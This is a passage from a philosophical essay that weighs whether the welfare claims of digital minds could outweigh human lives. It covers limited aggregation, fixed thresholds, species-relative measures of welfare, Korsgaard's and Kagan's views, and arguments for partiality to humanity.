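Curran first considers the case *ex ante*, in terms of each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Each patient gains near-certain survival, while each of the 100 million gains a one-in-two-million chance of being saved. She thinks such a tiny chance is irrelevant when someone else faces near-certain death. For example, someone who sees a child choking across the road has to cross and help, despite a very small risk of being hit by a car.

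One could also look at the case *ex post*, in terms of who will end up better or worse off. This favours helping large groups if their risks are independent, but not if they all live or die together. Moreno compares two ways of reducing the risk of death by 0.001 for each of 1,000 people:

- If the people have a disease and their risks are independent, there is a chance of over 60% that the reduction saves at least one life.
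- If they are all on a ship that may sink, that chance is only 0.1%, although the reduction still saves one life on average.

Human extinction is like the sinking of the ship, because it would prevent all future generations from existing. Curran (2025) concludes in *Longtermism and aggregation* that efforts to improve the far future generate extremely weak claims on both the *ex ante* and the *ex post* approach. Curran argues that Arthur cannot justify letting the ten patients die by pointing to people who would otherwise have died, because funding the research would almost certainly save nobody.

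Heikkinen prefers the *ex ante* approach because of an example from Frick. One vaccine would leave each of a million children with a 1% risk of death, while another would certainly kill 10,000 children whom doctors can identify in advance. The same number of children die either way, but the second vaccine seems worse, and only the *ex ante* approach explains why.

These arguments count against sacrificing living people for a tiny chance of a vast digital civilisation. But they also weaken the case for protecting humanity from AI, since on Curran's view Arthur should treat the ten patients rather than fund the safety research. Curran acknowledges that some readers will conclude that refusing to aggregate is a mistake, because it would also discourage precautions against natural disasters. Moreno thinks critics of aggregation can support work on extinction risks if it is likely enough to succeed.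 For example, every living person would have a substantial claim to a policy that cut the risk of a violent takeover from 10% to 5%.

### One mind with an enormous claim

If numbers don't matter, the individual with the strongest single claim takes priority. Moreno expects that individual to live in the far future, because most individuals will. In her argument, only the low probability of helping future individuals stops them from taking priority. But that probability would not be low for an existing digital mind whose operator could help it by giving it more computing power.

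Suppose an existing digital mind has welfare 10 and a human's resources could raise it to 1,000. The human would lose 10 and the digital mind would gain 990, so the digital mind has the stronger claim when the two are compared one to one. It would still have the stronger claim if helping it required the resources of a billion humans, because no single human would lose as much as it would gain. A utilitarian, by contrast, would protect any group of 100 or more humans, since their combined loss would be greater than 990.

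| Choice | Total view | Pairwise comparison | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for one human, or 0.001 each for a trillion digital minds | Digital minds | Human | Human |
| 10 for one human, or 10 each for ten digital minds | Digital minds | Tie | Digital minds |
| 10 for one human, or 990 for one digital mind | Digital mind | Digital mind | Digital mind |
| 10 each for a billion humans, or 990 for one digital mind | Humans | Digital mind | Humans, but only if their claims are relevant |

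Humans can therefore do worse under pairwise comparison than under utilitarianism. Whether limited aggregation has the same result depends on what makes a claim relevant. If claims 99 times weaker than the strongest one are irrelevant, a billion human lives cannot outweigh the happiness of one digital mind. Humans do better under Voorhoeve's test. Nobody has to give up their life so that someone else can enjoy a hundred lifetimes' worth of happiness, so the humans' claims are relevant, and 100 of them outweigh the digital mind's.

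Even on Voorhoeve's test, one human loses to one digital mind, and humans could lose everything through a series of small losses. Suppose a digital mind would lose 990 units of welfare if its operator deleted it, and keeping it running would deprive each of a billion humans of 0.001 units, or about three days' worth of welfare. If people are required to make sacrifices of that size to save a life, the humans' claims are irrelevant, although their combined loss is about a thousand times the digital mind's. If another 10,000 digital minds then needed saving one after another, the same reasoning would require all billion humans to give up everything. A defender of limited aggregation could treat the whole series as one choice, in which each human's life is at stake, but only if people could foresee the series.

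Other adjustments to the strength of claims do not solve the problem:

- Moreno suggests that claims are stronger when they come from people who are worse off. If we measure this priority by taking the square root of welfare, the digital mind that could rise from 10 to 1,000 still has a claim nine times as strong as the human's.
- If we discount claims by probability, the digital mind's claim is stronger than the human's as long as the chance of success is above about 1%. For a mind that could gain a million units, the chance would only have to be above 0.001%.

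An individual's claim can also be enormous because its life is very long. Suppose a digital mind will live for ten million subjective years, and a human's resources could add 0.0001 units of welfare to each year. Each year's gain is less than a thousandth of the welfare in an average year of the human's life, but the total is 1,000 units. The separateness of persons is no objection to adding up these gains, because they all go to the same individual. If claims a hundred times weaker are irrelevant, this barely noticeable improvement would outweigh any number of human lives. Critics of aggregation could also refuse to add up small gains within a life, but they would need a different reason.

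These arguments are about whom to help. If the resources belong to the humans, constraints like McMahan's might forbid taking them. But a government that has to ration electricity is deciding whom to help, so such constraints may not apply.

### Horton's dilemma

Limited aggregation also runs into trouble when the members of a group have claims of different strengths. Joe Horton, building on work by Patrick Tomlin, argued in 2018 that we should therefore always aggregate. Steuwer illustrates the problem with three grades of impairment. One severe impairment is as bad as ten moderate ones, one moderate impairment is as bad as ten mild ones, and mild impairments are irrelevant to severe ones. Defenders of limited aggregation have to say which other claims a claim must be relevant to, and two natural answers lead to strange results:

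- **The strongest claim in the whole case.** We should save 111 people from mild impairments before 11 people from moderate ones. Now add a person with a severe impairment to the group of 111. The mild impairments become irrelevant, and the 11 moderate ones outweigh the severe one. Adding someone in greater need to a group has made it wrong to save that group.
- **Only the claims it directly opposes.** We should save one person from a severe impairment before 1,000 people from mild ones. Now add 11 people with moderate impairments to each side. Ten of those on the second side balance the severe impairment, and the eleventh balances one of those on the first side. That leaves ten moderate impairments on the first side, which the 1,000 mild ones outweigh. We should now save the second group, although both sides have gained the same claims.

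Steuwer proposes balancing claims against each other one at a time, starting with the strongest, and giving people with strong claims a veto. They can exclude weaker, irrelevant claims that would otherwise stop them from being saved. In the first case, the person with the severe impairment has no reason to exclude the 111, who are on the same side. In the second, that person can exclude the 1,000. Steuwer thinks this veto follows from respect, because abandoning someone for the sake of people with minor problems trivialises that person's plight.

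Steuwer's view also has an odd result. In one of his examples, we should save one person with a severe impairment and 11 people with mild ones rather than 11 people with moderate ones. But if we add another person with a severe impairment to each group, we should save the group with the moderate impairments, because it now includes someone who can veto the mild claims. Steuwer accepts this because he thinks the new person changes what we can justify to whom. The result is still uncomfortably similar to the problem Horton raised.

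Horton also objects that limited aggregation can favour one group in each of two separate choices but the other group when the choices are combined. Steuwer answers that every form of limited aggregation has this feature, because combining choices changes how people's claims relate to one another. That may be true, but the feature makes the protection of humans easier to manipulate. Limited aggregation could support two measures that each protect some humans, but oppose them if a legislature put them in the same bill.

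Views that refuse to add up claims give a veto to whoever has the strongest claim. This protects a human from being outweighed by a crowd of digital minds with trivial interests. But if a digital mind has the strongest claim, it can override the humans' minor interests in the same way.

### A fixed threshold

Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, try to avoid these problems by drawing a fixed line between two kinds of claim. Claims to "fundamental conditions" fall above the line. These conditions are what human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as close relationships, learning and play. They include food, health, the ability to think, and control over the direction of one's life. Claims to luxuries, or to be free of minor problems like liver spots, fall below the line.

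Among claims above the line, strength and numbers both still count, so preventing enough people from losing their legs can outweigh saving a life. Claims below the line never count against claims above it. Whether a claim is above the line does not depend on which other claims are present, so adding the same people to both sides cannot change the result.

The threshold also avoids a puzzle from Alastair Norcross. On standard versions of limited aggregation, we should save ten people from severe impairments rather than one person from death, and 100 people from mild impairments rather than those ten, but one person from death rather than those 100. These judgments form a circle, which a fixed threshold prevents because mild impairments below it count against neither death nor severe impairments.

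Humans would be much safer from super-beneficiaries under this approach. Liao and Lim would save one person from losing a limb rather than give a million dollars each to a million people who would spend it on luxuries. If a digital mind at welfare 10 already has everything it needs for a good life, raising its welfare to 1,000 is also a luxury and cannot justify letting a human die. Nor can raising it to a million, or raising a trillion digital minds to that level. When all the competing claims are below the line, Liao and Lim think we may satisfy whichever we like. Humans could therefore spend their surplus on themselves, even if digital minds would enjoy it more.

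The threshold doesn't help humans when digital minds have basic needs of their own. A digital mind facing deletion would lose everything it needs for a good life, so its claim would outweigh any number of human claims to luxuries. If 99 million digital minds needed electricity to survive, as in a version of Shulman and Bostrom's example about basic income, humans might have to give up everything beyond their own basic needs. If lives were at stake on both sides, the number of digital minds would count against the humans.

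Liao and Lim define the line by what humans need, so it is also unclear where the line should be for digital minds. A designer could build a mind that needed an entire data centre to think or have friends. Its claim to the data centre would then seem to be above the line.

Another worry is that two nearly identical harms can fall on opposite sides of the line. If a one-inch cut is just serious enough to affect someone's basic health and a 0.9-inch cut is not, preventing a single one-inch cut takes priority over preventing any number of 0.9-inch cuts. Liao and Lim reply that the two cuts would differ in kind, because only the longer one threatens a person's ability to live well. They also allow the line to be vague, like the boundary between orange and red.

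It may be harder to accept that preventing one such cut would take priority over any amount of happiness for any number of beings. Liao and Lim find their similar conclusion about the limb acceptable because their theory concerns what we are required to do, not which outcome is best. An advocate of succession could therefore accept the threshold and still think a digital world would be better, as long as nobody had to violate the threshold to create it.

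### Interests that do not count against a life

Zhang offers another reason why extra happiness might not count against a human life. He argues that some values can deprive an opposing interest of all its force. For example, a stamp collector who would inherit money if his uncle died has no reason to hasten the death, not even a weak one. Similarly, someone who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table has misunderstood the painting's kind of value. For Zhang, a person's interest in avoiding a headache gives us no reason to let someone else die.

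If extra happiness for someone who already has a good life is also the wrong kind of reason, its intensity does not matter. But Zhang's examples involve comparatively trivial interests, and a hundred lifetimes' worth of happiness is not obviously trivial.

If the digital minds' interests do count, other parts of Zhang's theory favour them. He argues we should save two people before one because everyone deserves equal consideration. If I save A and let two others die, but would not give greater weight to saving B when only one other would die, I treat A's life as more important than B's. The same argument supports saving two digital minds before one human, if all three lives are equally important. Zhang also thinks what we are willing to give up for someone's interest should be in proportion to its weight, which would favour a digital mind with much more at stake.

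Zhang also criticises Voorhoeve's test of relevance. Suppose Ann has promised to save Ben's life even if she loses both arms doing so. She may not be allowed to put her arms before his life, but a third party deciding whom to help should still take the loss of her arms into account. The same problem could arise if humans promised to let digital minds replace them in exchange for a share of the wealth the digital minds produced. Voorhoeve's test might then imply that the humans' lives were irrelevant to everyone else's decisions, which is hard to believe.

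### Blocking both numbers and intensity

None of these views protects humans from both large numbers of digital minds and very intense digital lives in every case. A defender of humanity could come closer by combining four ideas:

- Merely possible beings have no claims, so nobody has to create digital minds, however happy they would be.
- A fixed threshold prevents extra happiness from outweighing basic needs.
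- All claims to go on living are equally strong, however much welfare the lives contain, so a digital mind facing deletion has no stronger claim than a human facing death.
- People limit the number of digital minds before creating them, so that humans are not a small minority when basic needs conflict.

Shiller's peaceful replacement would still be permissible, because people who choose not to have children leave nobody's claim unmet.

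The third idea has some basis in Liao and Lim's theory, which concerns the conditions for a good life rather than amounts of welfare. But the idea implies that a 20-year-old with 60 good years ahead has no stronger claim to life-saving treatment than someone who would die a week later anyway. Counting years of life regardless of how good they are would avoid this, but then a digital mind that could live for 10,000 years would again have a much stronger claim than a human.

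The fourth idea works only if people act in time. Once digital minds with equal claims to life greatly outnumber humans, limited aggregation favours the digital minds. Giving each side an equal chance, as Taurek and Lübbe recommend, would then protect humans better, but the same rule would apply when humans were the majority. If one digital mind needed all the world's electricity to survive, it would have a 50% chance of getting it, even if eight billion humans would die without it. Counting numbers only when they favour humans would avoid this, but the strength of individual claims gives no reason to do so.

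## Should welfare be measured against what a being's kind can reach?

Nearly all the views discussed so far assume that one scale can measure both human and digital welfare. One objection is that how well off a being is depends on what its kind can reach, so a flourishing dog may be as well off as a flourishing human. Another is that whatever is good is good for some particular creature, so the goods of different creatures do not add up to a total. Someone can accept either claim without the other. For example, a species-relative measure gives every being a score, and those scores can still be added up.

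### Well-being and fortune

Most people think that a healthy dog is not badly off, although a human with no more good in her life than the dog has would be. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan mentions an exception, the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who reportedly would not move his cat from his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat. To account for the common view, McMahan distinguishes a being's level of well-being from its "fortune", which is how that level compares with some standard. He thinks that when justice requires us to help the badly off, the badly off are those with bad fortune, because otherwise we might owe dogs compensation for not being human.

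The Species Norm Account compares a being's well-being with the levels that its species' characteristic capacities make possible. The standard can't be the species' average at the time, because almost everyone was unfortunate when human life was nasty, brutish and short, and a comparison with the average wouldn't show this.

Peter Vallentyne's 2005 paper *Of Mice and Men* shows why egalitarians might want such a standard. Mice have far less welfare than humans, so if mice matter morally and justice favours equality, we apparently ought to transfer a great many resources from humans to mice. Vallentyne calls this the Problematic Conclusion. He suggests that justice should instead equalise fortune, meaning well-being relative to a being's capacities, so that a contented mouse has no claim to a human's resources.

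Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach also relies on species norms. Under it, justice requires giving each creature the chance to live a life characteristic of its kind, up to a threshold. A human who lacks food or health is below the threshold, and a digital mind already above its own could not demand the human's resources just to become happier. But like Liao and Lim's fixed threshold, this gives humans little protection against a kind of mind that needs a whole data centre to reach its threshold. *Animals And The Limits Of Justice* objects that Nussbaum merely assumes that the differences between humans and other animals are weighty enough to justify very different treatment.

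### Nine out of ten and 900 out of 1,000

Suppose that the best human life has welfare 10 and the best life for a certain kind of digital mind has welfare 1,000. The simplest species-relative measure gives each being the score

score = welfare ÷ highest welfare its kind can reach

| Being | Welfare | Highest for its kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving human | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Average human | 7 | 10 | 0.7 |
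| Thriving digital mind | 900 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Struggling digital mind | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Thriving mouse | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If welfare is measured against what a being's kind can reach, a thriving human and a thriving digital mind are equally well off, so replacing one with the other gains nothing. This is an advantage over critical-level views and Bader's person-affecting ranking, which both favour the digital mind in a one-for-one swap.

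But on this measure, the digital mind at 500 counts as worse off than the human at 9, although it has more than fifty times as much welfare. On a view that gives priority to the worse off, we should help the digital mind first. If hardware were scarce and most digital minds lived at half their potential, they would be an underprivileged class, and comfortable humans might have to support them.

By this measure, the mouse is also better off than the average human, so replacing average humans with thriving mice would be an improvement. The same goes for a simple program that always had 0.1 units of welfare and could never have more. It would get a perfect score, and humans would score lower because they rarely live as well as they could. Since a higher maximum does not itself improve the score, designers could do better by building minds with a low maximum that is easy to reach.

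The number of beings also still matters on this measure. Ten thriving digital minds have a combined score of 9, ten times the human's 0.9. One could combine the measure with Bader's ranking, on which populations of different sizes are incomparable. Replacing one human with ten digital minds would then be neither better, worse nor equally good, and replacing one thriving human with one thriving digital mind would be equally good. But replacing a human whose welfare is 9 with a digital mind whose welfare is 950 would still be better.

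A relative score changes how much every gain and loss counts, which a separate critical level for digital minds does not. One unit of welfare raises the human's score as much as 100 units raise the digital mind's. If some electricity could give the human 1 unit or the digital mind 100, it would not matter who got it. If more efficient hardware let the digital mind gain 200 units from the same electricity, the digital mind should get it. So the measure cancels the digital mind's advantage in capacity for welfare, but not any advantage it has from needing less electricity.

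This exchange rate is hard to accept for pain. Suppose a human and a digital mind have the same headache, which lowers the welfare of each by 1 unit. The human's score falls by 0.1 and the digital mind's by 0.001, so the same pain counts for a hundredth as much in a being that could have been much happier. Similarly, a pain that lowers a mouse's welfare by 0.05 units counts for more than an injury that lowers a human's by 4.

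McMahan avoids these results because he doesn't use fortune to measure how good a life is. He thinks we are not unfortunate for not being gods, but that higher beings can have lives more worth living than ours and that it would be good to become one. On this view, a human at 9 is not unfortunate, but a digital mind at 900 still has a hundred times as much well-being. This use of the idea is more plausible, but it doesn't answer the argument for succession, which depends on how much welfare digital minds would have, not on whether humans are unfortunate.

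### Which norm applies?

McMahan also rejects measuring a being's fortune by the norm for its species. He imagines genetic engineers giving a chimpanzee the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. Brain damage later returns it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among the others. By the norm for its species, it is no worse off than they are, yet it has clearly suffered a misfortune. In another version, enhanced chimpanzees breed until they outnumber the ordinary ones. The norm for the species rises, so by that standard the ordinary chimpanzees become unfortunate even though nothing in their lives has changed.

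The norm for a kind of software would be even easier to change, since an operator could simply run more copies of one version than of another. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind might also have a telos, a purpose or essential nature that it flourishes by realising, and that its creator's intentions might define that telos. A company could then give its minds an easy purpose so that they count as flourishing, or a very demanding one so that they have a stronger claim to resources.

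Even the human norm might apply to beings that aren't human. In early work, Nussbaum identified human beings by features such as thinking about the future and engaging in ethical conversation. McMahan objects that Martians could have these features, while some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack them. Digital minds could also have these features. If they therefore counted as the same kind as us, the highest welfare for that kind would be 1,000, and a human at 9 would score only 0.009. Humans would have a very strong claim to help as the worst off, but replacing them one for one with digital minds would again be a huge improvement.

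McMahan's own proposal, the Native Potential Account, compares a being's well-being with what it could have reached with the highest capacities it has ever had, or was born with the potential to develop. This gives the right result for the injured chimpanzee. But McMahan admits that he cannot say exactly where native potential ends and outside improvement begins. If eye transplants were routine, we would readily say that someone born blind because of defective eyes had the potential to see, but we are less willing to say that a dog has the potential for human intelligence because a surgeon could enlarge its brain.

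Digital minds may have no such boundary. If a mind's potential includes whatever it could do with more processors, that potential is limited only by its operator's budget, and almost every digital mind is badly off. If its potential includes only what it can do on its present hardware, moving it to a faster machine raises the standard for judging its life. A flourishing mind could then count as unfortunate after an upgrade, even though its welfare stayed at 500.

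McMahan allows comparisons with others to matter in some cases. Someone who woke up to find that everybody else had become vastly more intelligent would be unfortunate. She would be lonely and unable to compete, and she would naturally measure herself against the others. But colonists on a distant planet who heard that this had happened on Earth would probably not consider themselves unfortunate, because they would compare themselves with one another. Humans might similarly remain content beside digital minds if they did not identify or compete with them. Grau argues in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that because McMahan allows such comparisons, he should also accept the species as a legitimate comparison class.

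### Good for whom?

Christine Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* (2018), a Kantian account of what people owe to animals, challenges the idea of a total in a different way. *Précis of fellow creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022) explains her view that value is "tethered", meaning that everything good is good for someone and everything important is important to someone. On this account, we have no standpoint from which to rank the creatures themselves. Metapsychology's *Fellow Creatures* quotes the book's denial that humans are "the universe's darlings". By the same reasoning, digital minds could not be more important than humans either.

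If a human loses 10 units of welfare so that an existing digital mind can gain 990, a utilitarian would call this an improvement of 980. Korsgaard would say that the change is better for the digital mind and worse for the human, and that no further fact makes it better overall. Sebo (2019) explains that utilitarians regard pleasure as good in itself, so a world with more of it can be better, whereas Korsgaard thinks pleasure is good only for whoever feels it.

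According to The New York Review of Books, Korsgaard thinks something can be good absolutely, but only if it is good for everyone. A takeover that kills humans does not meet this condition, however happy the digital minds are.

Korsgaard also thinks that what is good for a creature depends on its nature. A cow's life is no worse for lacking music, which cows can't appreciate, and a human life is no worse for lacking a kind of bliss that no human could feel. This resembles the species-norm view, but Korsgaard does not use it to give humans and cows comparable scores. She thinks it makes no sense to say that human lives are better than other animals' lives.

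Korsgaard thinks a creature's good consists in functioning well rather than in pleasure, and that pleasure is partly a way of perceiving what is good for oneself. A digital mind that was blissful whatever happened to it would lack this perception, so its bliss would not show that its life was going well. This undermines two of the routes to superhuman welfare that Shulman and Bostrom describe, stronger pleasures and more time spent in pleasure. Designers could respond by building minds that function extremely well and feel pleasure on the right occasions. But software may be unable to have a good of this kind, because Korsgaard derives a creature's good from the way organisms maintain themselves and reproduce.

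She comes closest to discussing replacement when she considers people who would redesign nature to eliminate predators. She argues that changing animals so extensively does not benefit them, because it just replaces them with other animals. She compares this to gentrification, in which one community has to move out to make room for a more convenient one, and says it "doesn't do anyone any good". The same could be said of replacing humans with happier digital minds, and perhaps of altering humans so radically that they became posthuman.

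But Korsgaard thinks we have a reason to preserve the communities on which individual animals depend, not species as such. That reason would protect humans only while there were humans who needed one another. Her account therefore gives no clear objection to Shiller's voluntary replacement, as long as the last generation had all the company and support it needed.

### Agony and mild discomfort

If Korsgaard's view implied that no comparisons between creatures make sense, it would conflict with some very firm moral judgements. Suppose a doctor has one dose of painkiller and two patients, one in agony and one with a slight headache. Almost everyone thinks the doctor should treat the patient in agony. Most people would also relieve a dog's agony before a human's slight headache.

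Korsgaard can accept these judgements, because she denies only that we can rank creatures or add up their goods. The agony matters more to one patient than the headache does to the other. The doctor can recognise this by considering each patient's point of view in turn, without supposing that either patient is more important or that their pains can be added together.

It is harder to explain why the agony matters more without giving digital minds an advantage. If it matters more because it is more intense, a digital mind could have more at stake than any human, and its claim would take priority for the same reason as under pairwise comparison. The alternative explanation is that agony ruins a larger part of what is good for that particular creature, but this brings back the problems of relative scores, where an identical headache matters less to a mind that could have been much happier.

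In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard suggests that how good or bad things are for an animal depends on how unified its self is. Some good things may be better, and some bad things worse, for an animal with a more unified self. This could explain why we sometimes put people before simpler animals, without implying that people are more important.

If so, differences in capacity matter after all. A digital mind that remembered its whole life and followed a consistent plan for thousands of years might have a more unified self than any human, and so have more to gain and lose. A mind whose operator kept pausing, editing and merging it might have a less unified self than a human. Korsgaard's account would then protect humans from being replaced by some digital minds but not others, depending on how their designers built them. It would still rule out adding up trivial benefits to a trillion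 digital minds and weighing the total against a human life.

### Kagan's hierarchy

Shelly Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) uses greater capacities to justify giving some beings more moral weight. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, contrasts his view with unitarianism, on which similar interests count equally whoever has them. On Kagan's view, the interests of a being with higher moral status can count for more even when they are no stronger. He argues as follows:

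1. The features that make a being matter morally come in degrees.
2. Unless something prevents it, beings that have more of these features count for more.
3. People have more of them than other animals do, so people have a higher moral status.

Kagan also argues from how welfare should be distributed. As Crummett explains, many people think that distribution matters as well as the total. Kagan's example is a society in which men are extremely well off and women extremely badly off. If mice had the same status as people, the same concern would require us to shift resources from people to mice. This is Vallentyne's problem again, but Kagan solves it by giving mice a lower status.

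*Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* challenges the intuition behind the argument from distribution. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) questions whether the badness of a pain depends on who feels it. Unitarians can also explain why we would treat a human's toothache before a mouse's. A toothache can keep a human from working, learning or enjoying a friend's company, so relieving it may do more for her welfare even if both feel the same pain.

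Kagan's view gives humans an advantage over mice, but it may give digital minds the same kind of advantage over humans. If a digital mind's capacities gave it ten times our status, its 1,000 units of welfare would count as much as 10,000 of ours. In the standard example, its advantage over the human would rise from 100 to 1 to 1,000 to 1. Such a mind would be a super-patient as well as a super-beneficiary. Kagan accepts that "superior beings" are possible, and finds the idea humbling but not unacceptable.

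He thinks some differences in capacity need not affect status, because otherwise some ordinary adults would matter slightly more than others. He suggests that moral rules should suit the limited knowledge and motivation of the people who follow them. Such rules might recognise only about half a dozen levels of status, with one level for all normal adult humans. We would usually assign animals to a level by species or some broader group, but make exceptions for extraordinary individuals. For example, if a vitamin gave a golden retriever the mind of a person, we should give it a person's status.

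Digital minds that were only slightly more capable than us might therefore share our status. Kagan thinks we might need a few more levels of status if we met superior beings. His approach also makes the number of levels depend on who has to apply the rules. Digital minds that could measure psychological capacities quickly and accurately might be able to follow rules with hundreds of levels, which would weaken the reason for giving all normal adults the same status.

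### Can anything have a higher status than a human?

Shulman and Bostrom report the opposing view that humans already have "full moral status", which nothing can exceed. One defence of this view is that full status depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to understand and act on moral reasons. Rawls compared this kind of equality to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. On this account, a digital mind that reasoned a thousand times better than a human would have the same moral status as a human.

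Kagan objects to views on which moral status rises with capacity among animals but stops rising at the human level, because it is hard to see why differences in capacity should stop mattering within the human range. A defender of such a view can reply that understanding moral reasons is a difference in kind, because it makes a being a participant in morality and not only an object of concern. McMahan similarly describes a threshold of psychological capacity above which beings have an inherent worth that those below it lack.

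Some humans, including infants and people with very severe cognitive disabilities, are below any such threshold. McMahan argues in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that the possibility of enhancement worsens some inconsistencies in our beliefs about moral status but also offers new ways to understand why we think of ourselves as inviolable. There could also be another threshold above ours. Mice can't imagine what it is to act for a moral reason, and digital minds might have some equally important capacity that we can't imagine. This possibility makes it harder to be sure that human status is the highest there can be.

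Ruling out super-patients would in any case leave the claims of super-beneficiaries untouched.

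## May humans favour humanity because it is their own kind?

If your brother is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers are drowning on the other, most people think you may save him instead of them. He matters more to you, and that seems reason enough, even if his moral status is no higher than theirs. Partiality to humanity extends this thought to the whole species. On this view, humans may give humans extra weight because they are their own kind, without claiming that humans matter more from every point of view. Someone who holds it can accept that a digital mind has a human's moral status and a hundred times a human's welfare, and still reject the argument for succession.

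### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this partiality in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. He therefore thinks that Renaissance humanists, who mostly gave humans great importance in the scheme of things, made the same mistake as some later thinkers who gave them almost none. In his view, humans are important from their own point of view, and it is hardly surprising that humanity features in their values. When people hear that human beings are inside a burning building, they start a rescue without first asking how intelligent or self-aware the victims are.

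Singer would replace species membership with the qualities that make someone a person, such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those qualities should matter if being human does not. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters for the same reason, since we value that too. If they matter because the universe is better for containing them, the argument again relies on the cosmic point of view. One could put the same question to people who think the universe would be better with more bliss in it. A utilitarian can answer that bliss is good for whoever feels it. That is a reason to care about the digital minds that exist, but the conclusion that there should be more of them needs a further argument.

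Williams then imagines the arrival of aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much self-assertion by a species leads to instability, so they propose to manage us and painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and Williams expects utilitarians to collaborate. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams argues that we already have the ethical concept of loyalty to our species, but rarely need to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

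Suppose the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who have agreed to set aside their loyalty to humanity might be reluctant to accept this, but they could not be sure their reluctance wasn't another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is then the only question left.

The aliens' first proposal resembles handover to AI, and their second succession. The story is an effective warning about where a wholly impartial morality could lead, but it does not settle how much weight loyalty should have. Williams accepts that critics of speciesism are often right about how humans treat animals.

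### Membership, relationship, attachment and existing value

Williams holds that membership of the species is a reason to favour humans, and that "it's a human being" needs no further support. Kieran Setiya also appeals to membership in *Humanism* (2019), where he argues that people have a special reason to care about one another that does not extend to other animals. His view respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, which is hard to explain by their capacities. But Setiya compares humans with animals, and someone could agree with him about animals yet doubt that being human should outweigh the claim of a digital mind that can reason, plan and ask why it is not being helped.

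Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010) defends species-relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. The reason to favour humanity again comes from membership, here of a species with its own values. Shulman and Bostrom describe this as a "human-relative" moral reason to oppose creating posthumans. Humans could be right not to want a world of posthumans even if posthumans would be right to value their own lives. Humans can accept that a digital mind is far better off and still prefer a human future, so Agar doesn't need a species-relative measure of welfare, on which a digital mind at 900 might be no better off than a human at 9.

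Other philosophers try to justify favouring humans by appealing to a relationship among them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, compare two rescues from a burning building. In one, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien who is a person, and they think you must save the alien. In the other, the human is a person too, and they find it plausible that you may choose the human. They tentatively explain this by the biological and cultural history that only humans share, in which humans developed the capacities that make them persons.

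Scheffler's view bases the reason to favour humanity on people's attachments, because many human activities depend on there being successors. He illustrates this with P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but Scheffler expects that people in such a world would lose interest in many of their activities. Valuing a science or a tradition partly means wanting it to continue, so living people already have reasons to want a future for humanity. Someone without these attachments would not have the same reasons.

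G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh and colleagues illustrate his view with a plan to replace the Great Pyramid with a grander version on the same site. The original's value as that particular thing might be reason enough to leave it alone. Cohen also describes personal valuing, which depends on a thing's relation to the valuer. For example, a family might keep a shabby dining table because of the conversations they had around it. He thinks both kinds of valuing apply to human beings, who are valuable creatures and also "are us". He would not even want to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, because they belong to the package we cherish.

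Cohen's bias towards existing valuable things is the most direct reply to succession, because he resists replacing something valuable with something better. But the humans of the next century do not exist yet, so the bias can protect them only if the existing thing of value is humanity itself or its way of life. Cohen also accepts that a large enough gain can justify a replacement, although we should then lament what we have lost.

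| Source of the reason | Who appeals to it | Could digital minds come to share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Williams, Setiya, Agar | Only if they count as human |
| Relationship | Pugh and colleagues | Partly, by sharing our later history |
| Attachment | Scheffler | Yes, if people love them or entrust projects to them |
| Existing value | Cohen | Yes, once they exist |

### The comparison with racism

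Singer compares favouring one's own species with racism. A racist could also say that white people matter more to him, without claiming that they matter more to the universe. If sharing a race with someone doesn't justify favouring them, it is hard to see why sharing a species should.

Williams replies that when racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself. According to *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), Savulescu calls this difference an accident of history. Racists could have appealed to race alone, and defenders of humanity could invent excuses of their own, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they must work. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams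 against Savulescu. But racism without false excuses would be no better than racism with them, so this difference cannot be what makes loyalty to humanity acceptable.

Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends only on who can interbreed or what genes they have. If we discovered that half the people around us had always been made of silicon, we probably wouldn't mind much, which suggests that we never cared about species. Grau replies that "human being" is an everyday idea, older than genetics, and that it would still include our silicon neighbours. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it means that some digital minds might count as human too.

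Savulescu also changes the burning building example, so that everyone inside is human but permanently unconscious. Few people who knew this would think it worth using every resource to save them, and he concludes that being a person is what matters. Grau points out that many practices show respect for humanity apart from personhood, such as not eating our dead. Both could be right, because being human might count for something and being a person for much more. But the digital minds in the argument for succession would be persons, and Pugh and colleagues think that partiality to humanity provides only a weak reason when both sides are persons.

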